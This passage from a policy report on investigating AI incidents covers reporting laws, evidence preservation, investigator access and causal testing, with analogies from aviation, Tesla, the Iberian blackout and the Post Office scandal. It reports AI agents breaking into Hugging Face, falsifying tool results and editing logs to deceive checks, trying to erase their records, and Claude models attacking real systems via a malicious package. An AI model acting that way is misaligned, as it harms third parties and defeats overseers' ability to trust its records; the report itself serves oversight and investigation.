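ICAO's Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and draft reports outside the safety investigation. A designated authority, such as a court, can release them only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations.

The High Court in London had to strike that balance after a vintage jet crashed during an air show at Shoreham in August 2015, killing 11 people. Police wanted the surviving pilot's statements to air accident investigators and film from a cockpit camera. In 2016 the court released the film but refused the statements, partly because disclosure would discourage people from speaking to investigators in future. Protecting a statement still leaves prosecutors free to bring a case on other evidence. The police could question the pilot themselves, and prosecutors charged him with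 manslaughter, but a jury acquitted him.

The AI incident laws in the EU, California and New York create no comparable protection for interviews. The nine OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR and Redwood had to rely on promises from the company and the investigators, neither of whom can guarantee that a court or regulator won't demand the notes. This is a practical concern because the FTC is investigating METR too, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Walker reports that the commission was preparing demands that would compel AI executives to produce documents and testify. There is no public evidence that it has asked for METR's interview notes, but evaluators should warn witnesses before the interviews begin that it might.

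An agent's transcript needs no such privilege, because no witness gave it in confidence. Releasing it may reveal trade secrets or a user's private data, but a court can protect those.

### Williston: two legal questions about one crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. Neither the car nor its driver, Joshua Brown, braked, and Brown died.

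The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates road vehicles and can order a recall for a safety defect, so it asked whether the evidence pointed to one in Tesla's cars. In January 2017 it closed the inquiry without identifying a defect trend. All manufacturers' automatic emergency brakes at the time were designed mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, not to detect crossing traffic. Autopilot also required the driver's full attention, and NHTSA estimated that Brown could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at the car's speed of 74 miles an hour.

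The NTSB, which cannot order recalls, asked why this crash had happened and what would prevent another. In September 2017 it found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in those 37 minutes the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

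The agencies largely agreed about the events. Their conclusions differed in large part because they were answering different legal questions. It is hard to call a system defective if it works as designed and much like competing systems, even if the design makes misuse easy. NHTSA also stated that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed, so a company board would have been wrong to read the closure as clearance.

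But the law did not require NHTSA to reach the answer it did. In August 2021 the agency opened a new investigation after Teslas using Autopilot or a related feature repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how freely they could use Autopilot. That is close to what the NTSB found in 2017, and NHTSA reached it under the same statute as before. NHTSA had far more crashes to examine by then, so this doesn't prove that it could have justified a recall in January 2017. On the day it closed the case, it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

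In the meantime, in March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer at Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver in a crash nearly identical to the one at Williston. The NTSB again found that the system's design had contributed. This time it found that NHTSA had contributed too, by failing to develop a way of checking that manufacturers had adequate safeguards.

### The 40% figure

NHTSA's 2017 report stated that Tesla's crash rate fell by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag deployments per million miles, after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. The statistic remained in use after the inquiry ended, and Tesla cited it as evidence that Autopilot was safe.

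Quality Control Systems, a small statistical consultancy, sued to get the data and published its analysis in February 2019. Of the 43,781 cars in the data, only 5,714 had complete mileage for the periods before and after the installation. In those cars, the crash rate rose by 59% after the installation. For other cars, NHTSA had counted crashes from before the installation without counting all the miles driven in that period, which made its estimate of the earlier crash rate too high.

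The 59% figure does not show that Autosteer caused crashes. It comes from about 13% of the cars, which may not have been typical, and the data recorded whether a car had Autosteer, not whether the driver was using it. But the analysis removed the support for the 40% claim. NHTSA had already said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was. If it had published the data with the 40% figure in 2017, outsiders could have found the problem within weeks.

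### Mountain View: what a party may publish

Parallel inquiries also need a rule on public statements. Tesla's role in the 2018 Mountain View investigation ended after it published statements about the crash early. In one of them, the company said that the driver had received several warnings earlier in the drive to put his hands on the wheel, and that the car had not detected them there in the six seconds before the impact.

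The NTSB's preliminary report that June showed that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that the car had detected the driver's hands for 34 seconds of the final minute. The car had also accelerated in the last three seconds and steered towards the barrier. Tesla's statement was accurate but incomplete, and a reader would probably have concluded that the driver had ignored a series of warnings just before the crash.

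An agreement between AI inquiries should let a company warn users and announce repairs at once, because silence could cause more harm. It should bar the company from publishing selected evidence about the cause while others are still checking it. In return, the lead body should issue dated updates on the facts, so that the company does not have to stay silent for two years while others speculate about its product.

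### The Iberian blackout: four accounts and a dispute over data

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high, so power plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and led more plants to disconnect, and the grid collapsed within seconds.

Operators keep voltage within limits partly by having plants absorb reactive power, a component of alternating current that affects voltage but delivers no usable energy. The main dispute was over who had failed to provide enough voltage control.

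| Account | Main explanation | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish government, June 2025 | Too little voltage control available; some plants that should have provided it did not do so adequately, and some disconnected improperly | Responsible for energy policy; the state owns a fifth of the grid operator's parent company |
| Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, June 2025 | Conventional plants did not control voltage as the rules required; some plants disconnected too early | Had chosen which plants should be available |
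| Aelec, the large generators' association | Red Eléctrica scheduled too few plants able to control voltage | Its members own many of the plants |
| European expert panel, final report, March 2026 | Many interacting factors, with no single cause | Drawn largely from grid operators and regulators, but led by experts from unaffected operators |

The panel identified several factors, including oscillations in the grid before the collapse, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, and rapid reductions and disconnections of generation in Spain. Many solar and wind plants ran in a fixed mode that did not respond when the voltage rose. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

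The findings suggest that Red Eléctrica and the generators could both be partly right. More plants on standby might have prevented the blackout, and so might better performance from the plants already running. Each side could therefore claim that the blackout would not have happened if the other had done its job. A court may still have to decide who broke which rule, but engineers can fix both weaknesses before then.

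The inquiries also argued about data. In its October 2025 factual report, the panel said it had struggled to get complete records, particularly of which plants had disconnected and why. Operators also had little direct data on the output of small solar installations. The generators complained that Red Eléctrica had not shared enough of its data, and the Spanish government withheld company names and other confidential details from its published report. Red Eléctrica was a party to the dispute and a main source of evidence. A neutral custodian could have given each side the same records, though not measurements that nobody had made.

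### Which laws oblige an AI developer to report

A government can coordinate inquiries only if it learns of an incident. The duties to report were as follows in early December 2026.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; under the code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
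| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The same harms, without the code's addition | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not yet; from December 2027 for one large group |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
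| New York RAISE Act | The same definition as California | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two states' laws. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

A company can meet the short reporting deadlines without knowing the cause of the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, notes that Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that filing a report under the EU rules for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing.

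### Why the Hugging Face incident fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports that a spokesperson for the office defended the law, saying it was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

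Most categories in the definition require physical injury or a catastrophe, and nobody has reported either. The remaining category, deception of the developer that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, is harder to dismiss. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exclusion does not clearly apply. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence that agents had falsified transcripts. The falsifications were small, and the state's answer may still be right, but the state should have reconsidered it once it had that evidence.

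OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the European rules required it to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident seems to count harm to property only when the property is physical. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither is binding, though OpenAI has signed the code. The Act also generally covers only models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack. LawAI considers the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, a firmer basis for the duty to report.

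OpenAI did not treat every incident this way. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

### A report does not guarantee an investigation

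None of these laws requires an independent investigation after a report. SB 53 requires a developer to report little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends that the reporting duty cover models in training, evaluation and internal use.

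Authorities can still investigate under other powers. The EU's AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The request to Anthropic concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

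California may soon change its reporting threshold. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI suggests requiring a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. Developers could then no longer avoid reporting by judging the risk of catastrophe to be low. LawAI also proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish its findings. With those powers, the office could take the lead in collecting evidence after an incident at a Californian company, but it would still need agreements with federal and European investigators because it would have no authority over them.

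## Preserving evidence and getting access to the model

After an AI incident, the company must first stop the harm, but the quickest ways to stop a system also destroy evidence about it. Restarting a server clears its memory, and rebuilding a database removes anything an agent left there. Investigators who arrive two weeks later can examine only what somebody kept, whatever legal powers they have.

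### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime first collect the evidence that will vanish soonest, a rule known as the order of volatility. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems and rank nine kinds of evidence.

| Order | Evidence | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips running the model, including its internal activity | Until the next request, or less |
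| 2 | The context window, meaning all the text the model had in front of it | Until the request ends, unless the software logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Moments, unless someone is already recording them |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer and the agent software on it | Until a restart |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Until automatic deletion, if logging was on |
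| 6 | The document store that the system searches | Until someone adds, removes or re-indexes documents |
| 7 | The agent's saved notes and records of its tool calls | Long, if the software keeps them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Long, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and training records | Longest |

The people who first notice the harm usually can't get access to the evidence that lasts longest. For example, a clinic whose agent leaked patient files has its own mail server and perhaps a log of the agent's actions, but the vendor has the prompts, and the weights may belong to a third company. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that these lasting records often explain the cause best and tend to stay with the developer.

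Preserving the evidence at the top of the table depends on preparation, because nobody can recover a context window that the software never logged. Investigators can rarely recover the chips' memory after the event with present tools, so a team with only one hour should spend it on the host computer's memory and the logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested their procedure on a body of real investigations.

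### The first hours, days and weeks

In the first hour, someone with authority should suspend all automatic deletion and cut the system off from the network without switching it off. This stops most kinds of harm and leaves the memory intact for copying. If the system can still do damage inside the isolated network, responders should switch it off and record what evidence they lost and who made the decision.

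Responders should then copy the evidence before they repair anything, and store the copy where neither the AI system nor the staff under investigation can change it. They should also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes. Anyone who later doubts the copy can recompute the hashes and compare them with the originals.

OpenAI reports that it preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory installation on 5 July, but Wijk and colleagues say that replacing the installation the next day erased the old message board. Both statements can be true if the preserved storage still contains the old messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July and no board messages from the ten days before that date. They relied on OpenAI's word that nothing critical had happened in that time, so the next investigator should ask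 for the preserved storage.

Evidence left on a live system can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the new installation, and used them to regain administrator access. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for the message board. They also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines. These repairs were sensible, but each can erase evidence unless someone copies it first.

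Within days, investigators should also ask outsiders to keep their records. An agent that escapes leaves traces with cloud providers, web hosts and other companies, which may delete their logs within weeks because they don't know the logs are evidence. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The outside researchers who found the posts suspected that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had given METR and Redwood any data about it. The letter doesn't show that the posts were connected to the July attack, but it is a good reason to search the public web as well as the company's servers.

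Staff should write down what they saw in the same few days, before they have compared recollections or read a draft report.

Securing weights and checkpoints is a little less urgent, provided that nobody deletes them. OpenAI reports that it had locked down the weights of the research model's family by 23 July, but it then identified another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. A developer therefore needs an inventory of every copy. OpenAI isolated the checkpoints in restricted storage, which keeps a dangerous model out of use and still lets a later inquiry ask to study it.

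### What to freeze

A preservation request should name the items it covers, because a company can honestly read "all relevant records" in several ways. For an agent, it should include at least these:

- The exact model version. A product name is not enough, since a company may update the model behind it. The record should identify the checkpoint, the settings that control randomness, and any rule that sent some requests to a different model.
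- The prompts as the model received them, including the developer's standing instructions, retrieved documents and messages from other agents.
- The scaffolding code, which is the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions, with the permissions in force that day.
- Tool logs from both ends. Ezell and colleagues note that an agent may see only part of a program's error messages, so the agent's transcript can omit something the tool recorded.
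- Complete transcripts with the chain of thought and the time of each action. Harmless runs belong here too, because without them nobody can tell how unusual the behaviour was.
- Checkpoints from before and after the behaviour appeared.
- Training records, including the data, the tasks, the scores and the date of each change.
- The grader's code. In the Hugging Face incident, agents went to great lengths to deceive a transcript check that apparently did not exist, and the code is the best evidence of whether it did.
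- Staff messages, alerts and approvals, which may be the only record of why someone let a run continue.

The amount of data to preserve can be enormous. Losey, in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, cites OpenAI's statement that its investigation involved more than seven billion logs. Keeping everything at first is still safer, because investigators can't judge what is relevant until they understand the incident.

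The law gives limited help in preserving evidence. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 19 will require providers to keep those logs for at least six months, but many inquiries take longer. The European code of practice for the most capable models requires companies to keep incident documentation for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But a company can keep its written account of an incident and still lose the raw records behind it. GovAI recommends that the rules specify what data developers must preserve.

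### What each level of access can answer

An investigator's access level is how much of the system they can examine. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records, and white-box access adds the weights and training data.

| Access | Questions it can usually answer | Questions it can't answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the system behave this way today, how often, and after which inputs? | Is this the same model that caused the harm? Does the fault lie in the model, its instructions or a document it read? |
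| Grey-box | What did the agent see and do, and in what order? Did a malicious input reach it? Did the safeguards run? | Why did the model respond to that input as it did? Did training teach it to? |
| White-box | When in training did the behaviour appear? Which data or rewards is it linked to? | What did staff know and intend? |

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case of the financial adviser's agent, the advisory firm has grey-box access, which is more than the regulator has but less than the model's maker has. The firm finds that a suspicious document in the agent's store does not reproduce the bad advice by itself, and that the policy checks ran as configured. These findings give the firm medium confidence in its account. The regulator, which sees only outputs, later learns that the maker has already updated the model.

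To prevent that last problem, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model and settings that produced it. No established mechanism for this exists yet. As a stopgap, a regulator could require the maker to hash the weights on the day of the incident and deposit the hash. The maker could not then substitute a different model undetected.

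White-box access doesn't guarantee an answer either. Researchers can estimate which training examples most influenced an output, for instance, but in large models the estimates are approximate and other teams may struggle to reproduce them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating such results as indicators of a cause rather than proof.

Transcripts alone may not settle the most important question, which is whether the model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action does not establish misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason for it. It adds that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found such reasons. A developer has an interest in finding a benign reason, so it shouldn't be the only party able to examine the model.

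### What METR and Redwood received

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, with grey-box access. They could read the agents' raw chains of thought, which outsiders rarely see, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't query the model either.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | State of their conclusions |
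|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000 reconstructed entries; the full 1.2 million came late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | 1.2 million entries | Clearer on the agents' reasoning; very unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | Could reconstruct the joint projects and their order; found falsified records |

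The 1.2 million entries amount to just over 70,000 messages and files, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

The investigators tested how complete the early transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three of those 15 messages in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

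For the last visit, OpenAI supplied the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address, rather than selecting transcripts by signs of the intrusion as it had before. The investigators tested this larger set and traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in it. They concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of relevant board activity. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95%. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the set contained only slightly over 90% of what agents did on the board. It could also omit an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

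The fuller data changed the findings considerably. The investigators could now match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and work out which agents had started each project and which had joined it. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a project stage, but learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also found the falsified tool results, which an earlier search for deception had missed and which a report published after the second visit would not have included.

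This almost happened. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting the data would take a lot of time. Nine days later, it sent its own estimate of the gap and invited them back to see a fuller set. Any investigator who receives a sample chosen by the company should run a similar test and publish the result.

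Even the final transcripts lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but one estimate was off by about nine hours.

### When the system may have altered its own records

An agent or employee with enough access can change the evidence of what they did, so investigators should start by looking for a second copy that the suspect could not access. Many of OpenAI's agents edited log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI produced the transcripts by a separate mechanism, so the edits did not affect what investigators read. The falsified tool results were a harder problem because the false output went into the transcript itself. The best check for this is a record from the system that received the command, such as a server log.

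Records from two organisations are especially useful. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations matched on the stolen credentials and on an outside storage account, and Hugging Face had also recorded the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory installation. Agents had broken into both companies, so these records were not perfectly independent, but an agent would have had to make matching changes in both places to mislead everyone.

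If there are too many records to compare in full, investigators can compare a random sample with an independent copy. If all 300 entries in a sample match, investigators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries differ. But 1% of a million entries is 10,000, and one false entry could hide a decisive act. Investigators should therefore also check every entry on which a major finding depends.

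Gaps in the record need as much attention as changes to it, though they often have innocent explanations. Wijk and colleagues estimate that container resets erased the record of 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some agents hoped to trigger a reset to erase part of their record, but the investigators saw no sign that any succeeded.

The report should state which doubt remains and what it could affect. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, because they saw attempts to delete messages but none that worked. However, OpenAI collected its copy on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the cluster where Artifactory ran. A copy made on 14 July would have removed most of this doubt.

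In future, investigators may also have less of the model's written reasoning to compare with the records. Blumenthal's letter cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, was "less monitorable". It also cites warnings from safety researchers that technical changes in the model could make a similar investigation harder. If the researchers are right, logs kept outside the model will matter more.

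### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A transcript can reveal to competitors how a company trains its models. American courts handle a similar problem in patent cases by letting experts read source code in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. The same arrangement works for transcripts, but it leaves the company in charge of the machines. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, complained that OpenAI engineers had erased work stored on a machine provided for searching the company's training data. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the lawyers had requested. Investigators should have their own encrypted storage in the room. They also need to be able to return. Wijk and colleagues left at least one detail unconfirmed because they were off the premises when they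 wrote up their findings.

The security objection is strongest for the model itself. A company shouldn't give outsiders a copy of a model that has just broken into another firm. It can still let investigators write tests, watch a company engineer run them in an isolated environment, and keep the full output. OpenAI's decision to lock down its research model was reasonable, but it doesn't rule out such tests later.

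If investigators also fear that the company will delete the model, the company could place an encrypted copy of the weights in escrow with a third party, with the key divided so that neither the company nor the investigators can open it alone. This creates another copy that thieves could target. If investigators only worry that the company might later hand over the wrong model, depositing a hash of the weights is safer and much cheaper.

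Privacy is a good reason to restrict who reads the records, but not to destroy them. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September, and in November the judge ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. An incident inquiry can similarly restrict access to the full archive, search a sample with names removed, and open a named record only when a finding depends on it.

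These objections are weaker for the Hugging Face transcripts, which came from tests, not customers' conversations. Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the agents' records. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that credentials and details of exploitable flaws might have to be removed first, but researchers could study the behaviour without them.

Under any of these arrangements, a neutral custodian with the complete records can confirm whether the company has supplied everything an investigator requested. An evaluator already inside the company, as METR is at Anthropic, could help sooner by watching the first copies being made. Wijk and colleagues reached OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

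### Post Office Horizon: what restricted access can hide

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, generally had to repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

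English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters had little chance of finding such evidence, because the technical records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. A receptionist at the clinic would be in the same position if the vendor accused her of sending the patient files and relied on its own agent's log to prove it.

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. The firm's interim report of July 2013 described two defects that had affected 76 branches, but said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office used that statement to defend Horizon. Second Sight kept asking for more records, and in February 2015 one of its directors, Ian Henderson, told a parliamentary committee that the Post Office had refused to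 give Second Sight the full prosecution files. The Post Office ended the firm's contract the next month.

More than 500 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, then sued. The Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a record of faults and how to deal with them. It first disputed that the log was relevant and then argued that it belonged to Fujitsu. Once the experts for both sides had the log and thousands of Fujitsu's support records, they agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

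In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Some of these changes could look as if the branch had made them. The Post Office had denied for years that this kind of remote access was possible.

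Second Sight's interim statement was true of the evidence the firm had seen. But it was weak evidence about Horizon as a whole, because the firm hadn't examined the records most likely to reveal a wider problem. An investigator in that position should name the missing records in the same sentence as the finding, so that the company can't easily quote the finding alone.

In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, whose evidence it had used in prosecutions, had known about bugs and failed to disclose them. People appealing their convictions received that advice only in 2020. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

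A public inquiry under the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, had known or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained the "fiction" that its data was always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. His inquiry had the power to compel evidence, but in July 2023 it had to postpone the Fujitsu engineer's testimony because the Post Office had disclosed thousands of documents late.

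## Testing what made the model act as it did

Logs and transcripts show what an agent did and in what order. To find out why, investigators usually have to change a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

### From rival causes to predictions

Investigators should first define the behaviour so precisely that two people would count the same cases. For the clinic's email agent, "mishandled patient data" is too vague, but "sent a patient's file to someone who was neither that patient nor clinic staff" would work. They should then list every cause that anyone has seriously proposed, including dull ones such as a configuration error, and write down what they would expect to see from each cause but not from the others.

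| Suspected cause of the clinic's leak | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the vendor's prompt telling the agent to complete every request | Deleting the line makes leaks rarer | Leaks stay as common without it |
| An update to the model the week before | The previous version leaks less often, given the same prompt and email | Both versions leak equally often |
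| Training that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost | Later checkpoints leak more often than earlier ones | The rate is flat across checkpoints |
| A faulty filter that labelled the email as coming from a doctor | With the correct label, the agent ignores the instructions | The agent obeys them under either label |

Any of the four causes would make the agent sometimes leak files when it receives the malicious email, so reproducing the leak wouldn't favour one cause over another. Investigators should record their predictions before they run the tests, because people can easily explain afterwards why a result fits the cause they already believed in.

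A failure can also require two causes together. Suppose the agent leaks files only if the prompt contains the line and the filter mislabels the email. Removing either one stops the leaks, so two teams that each removed a different one could both report that they had found the cause. Testing all four combinations of the two conditions would show that the leak needed both.

### Rerunning the scenario with one change

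Rerunning the original scenario shows how often the behaviour occurs. To learn about causes, investigators change one feature of the environment at a time. They can also use a method called resampling, in which they restart the model from a chosen point in a saved transcript, edit the evidence it sees, and compare what it does next.

Anthropic used resampling to study incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store where most programmers get Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

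Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly written that they were in a simulation, and the company concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed this. Resampling undermined that explanation for Mythos 5. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief may have played some part but can't be the whole explanation.

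The same method produced different results for two other models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of what was in scope might have prevented that incident. An internal research model had stopped its attack after realising it was on the real internet, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic therefore thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

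Reruns can mislead investigators because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet. Editing a transcript can also alert a model to the test, so investigators should include a control with an equally large edit unrelated to the suspected cause.

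### How many reruns are enough

Suppose investigators suspect that a clinic's agent leaked a file because a line in the vendor's prompt tells it to complete every request. They send the agent malicious emails in 200 runs with the line and 200 without it, in random order so that any change in the service affects both groups. The agent leaks a file in 18 runs with the line (9%) and 3 without it (1.5%).

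The difference is 7.5 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 200 + 0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 3.2 to 11.8 points. This excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the line probably makes leaks more common. The investigators should be more careful about the size of the increase, because the observed rate was six times as high with the line, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1.8 to 20 times. Three leaks also occurred without the line, so something else can cause them.

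Suppose the vendor deletes the line, makes some other repairs and runs the test 300 times without a single leak. The true rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no leaks in 300 runs. If the vendor's customers receive 20,000 such emails a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 leaks. As a rule of thumb, zero cases in *n* runs rule out only rates above about 3 ÷ *n*, so the vendor would need about 3,000 runs without a leak to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

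These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the investigators used only ten different emails, they would have much less information than 200 independent runs would give, because an email that fools the agent once will probably fool it again. They should use many emails and compare each email's results with and without the line.

### Looking for the cause in training

A developer can search its training records for earlier forms of the behaviour and chart how often they occurred. If an agent cheated more often after graders began to reward cheating, the reward is a plausible cause. But the increase could also come from the model becoming more capable during training, or from a change in the mix of tasks. Giving every checkpoint the same test rules out the change in tasks as an explanation, but not the growth in capability.

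Anthropic searched for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It found instances in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training. This is evidence against the idea that those training tasks directly rewarded the tendency, though an earlier stage of training could still have produced it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

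A more direct test is ablation, in which the developer removes the suspect training data, retrains the model, and checks whether the behaviour becomes rarer. METR proposed in July 2026 that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and search the training data with AI classifiers, and it recommended ablations for especially thorough investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

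Retraining a leading model from scratch would usually cost too much. The developer could instead start from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour became common and train two copies, one with the suspect tasks and one without. It could also use a smaller model, but that model might not be capable of the behaviour.

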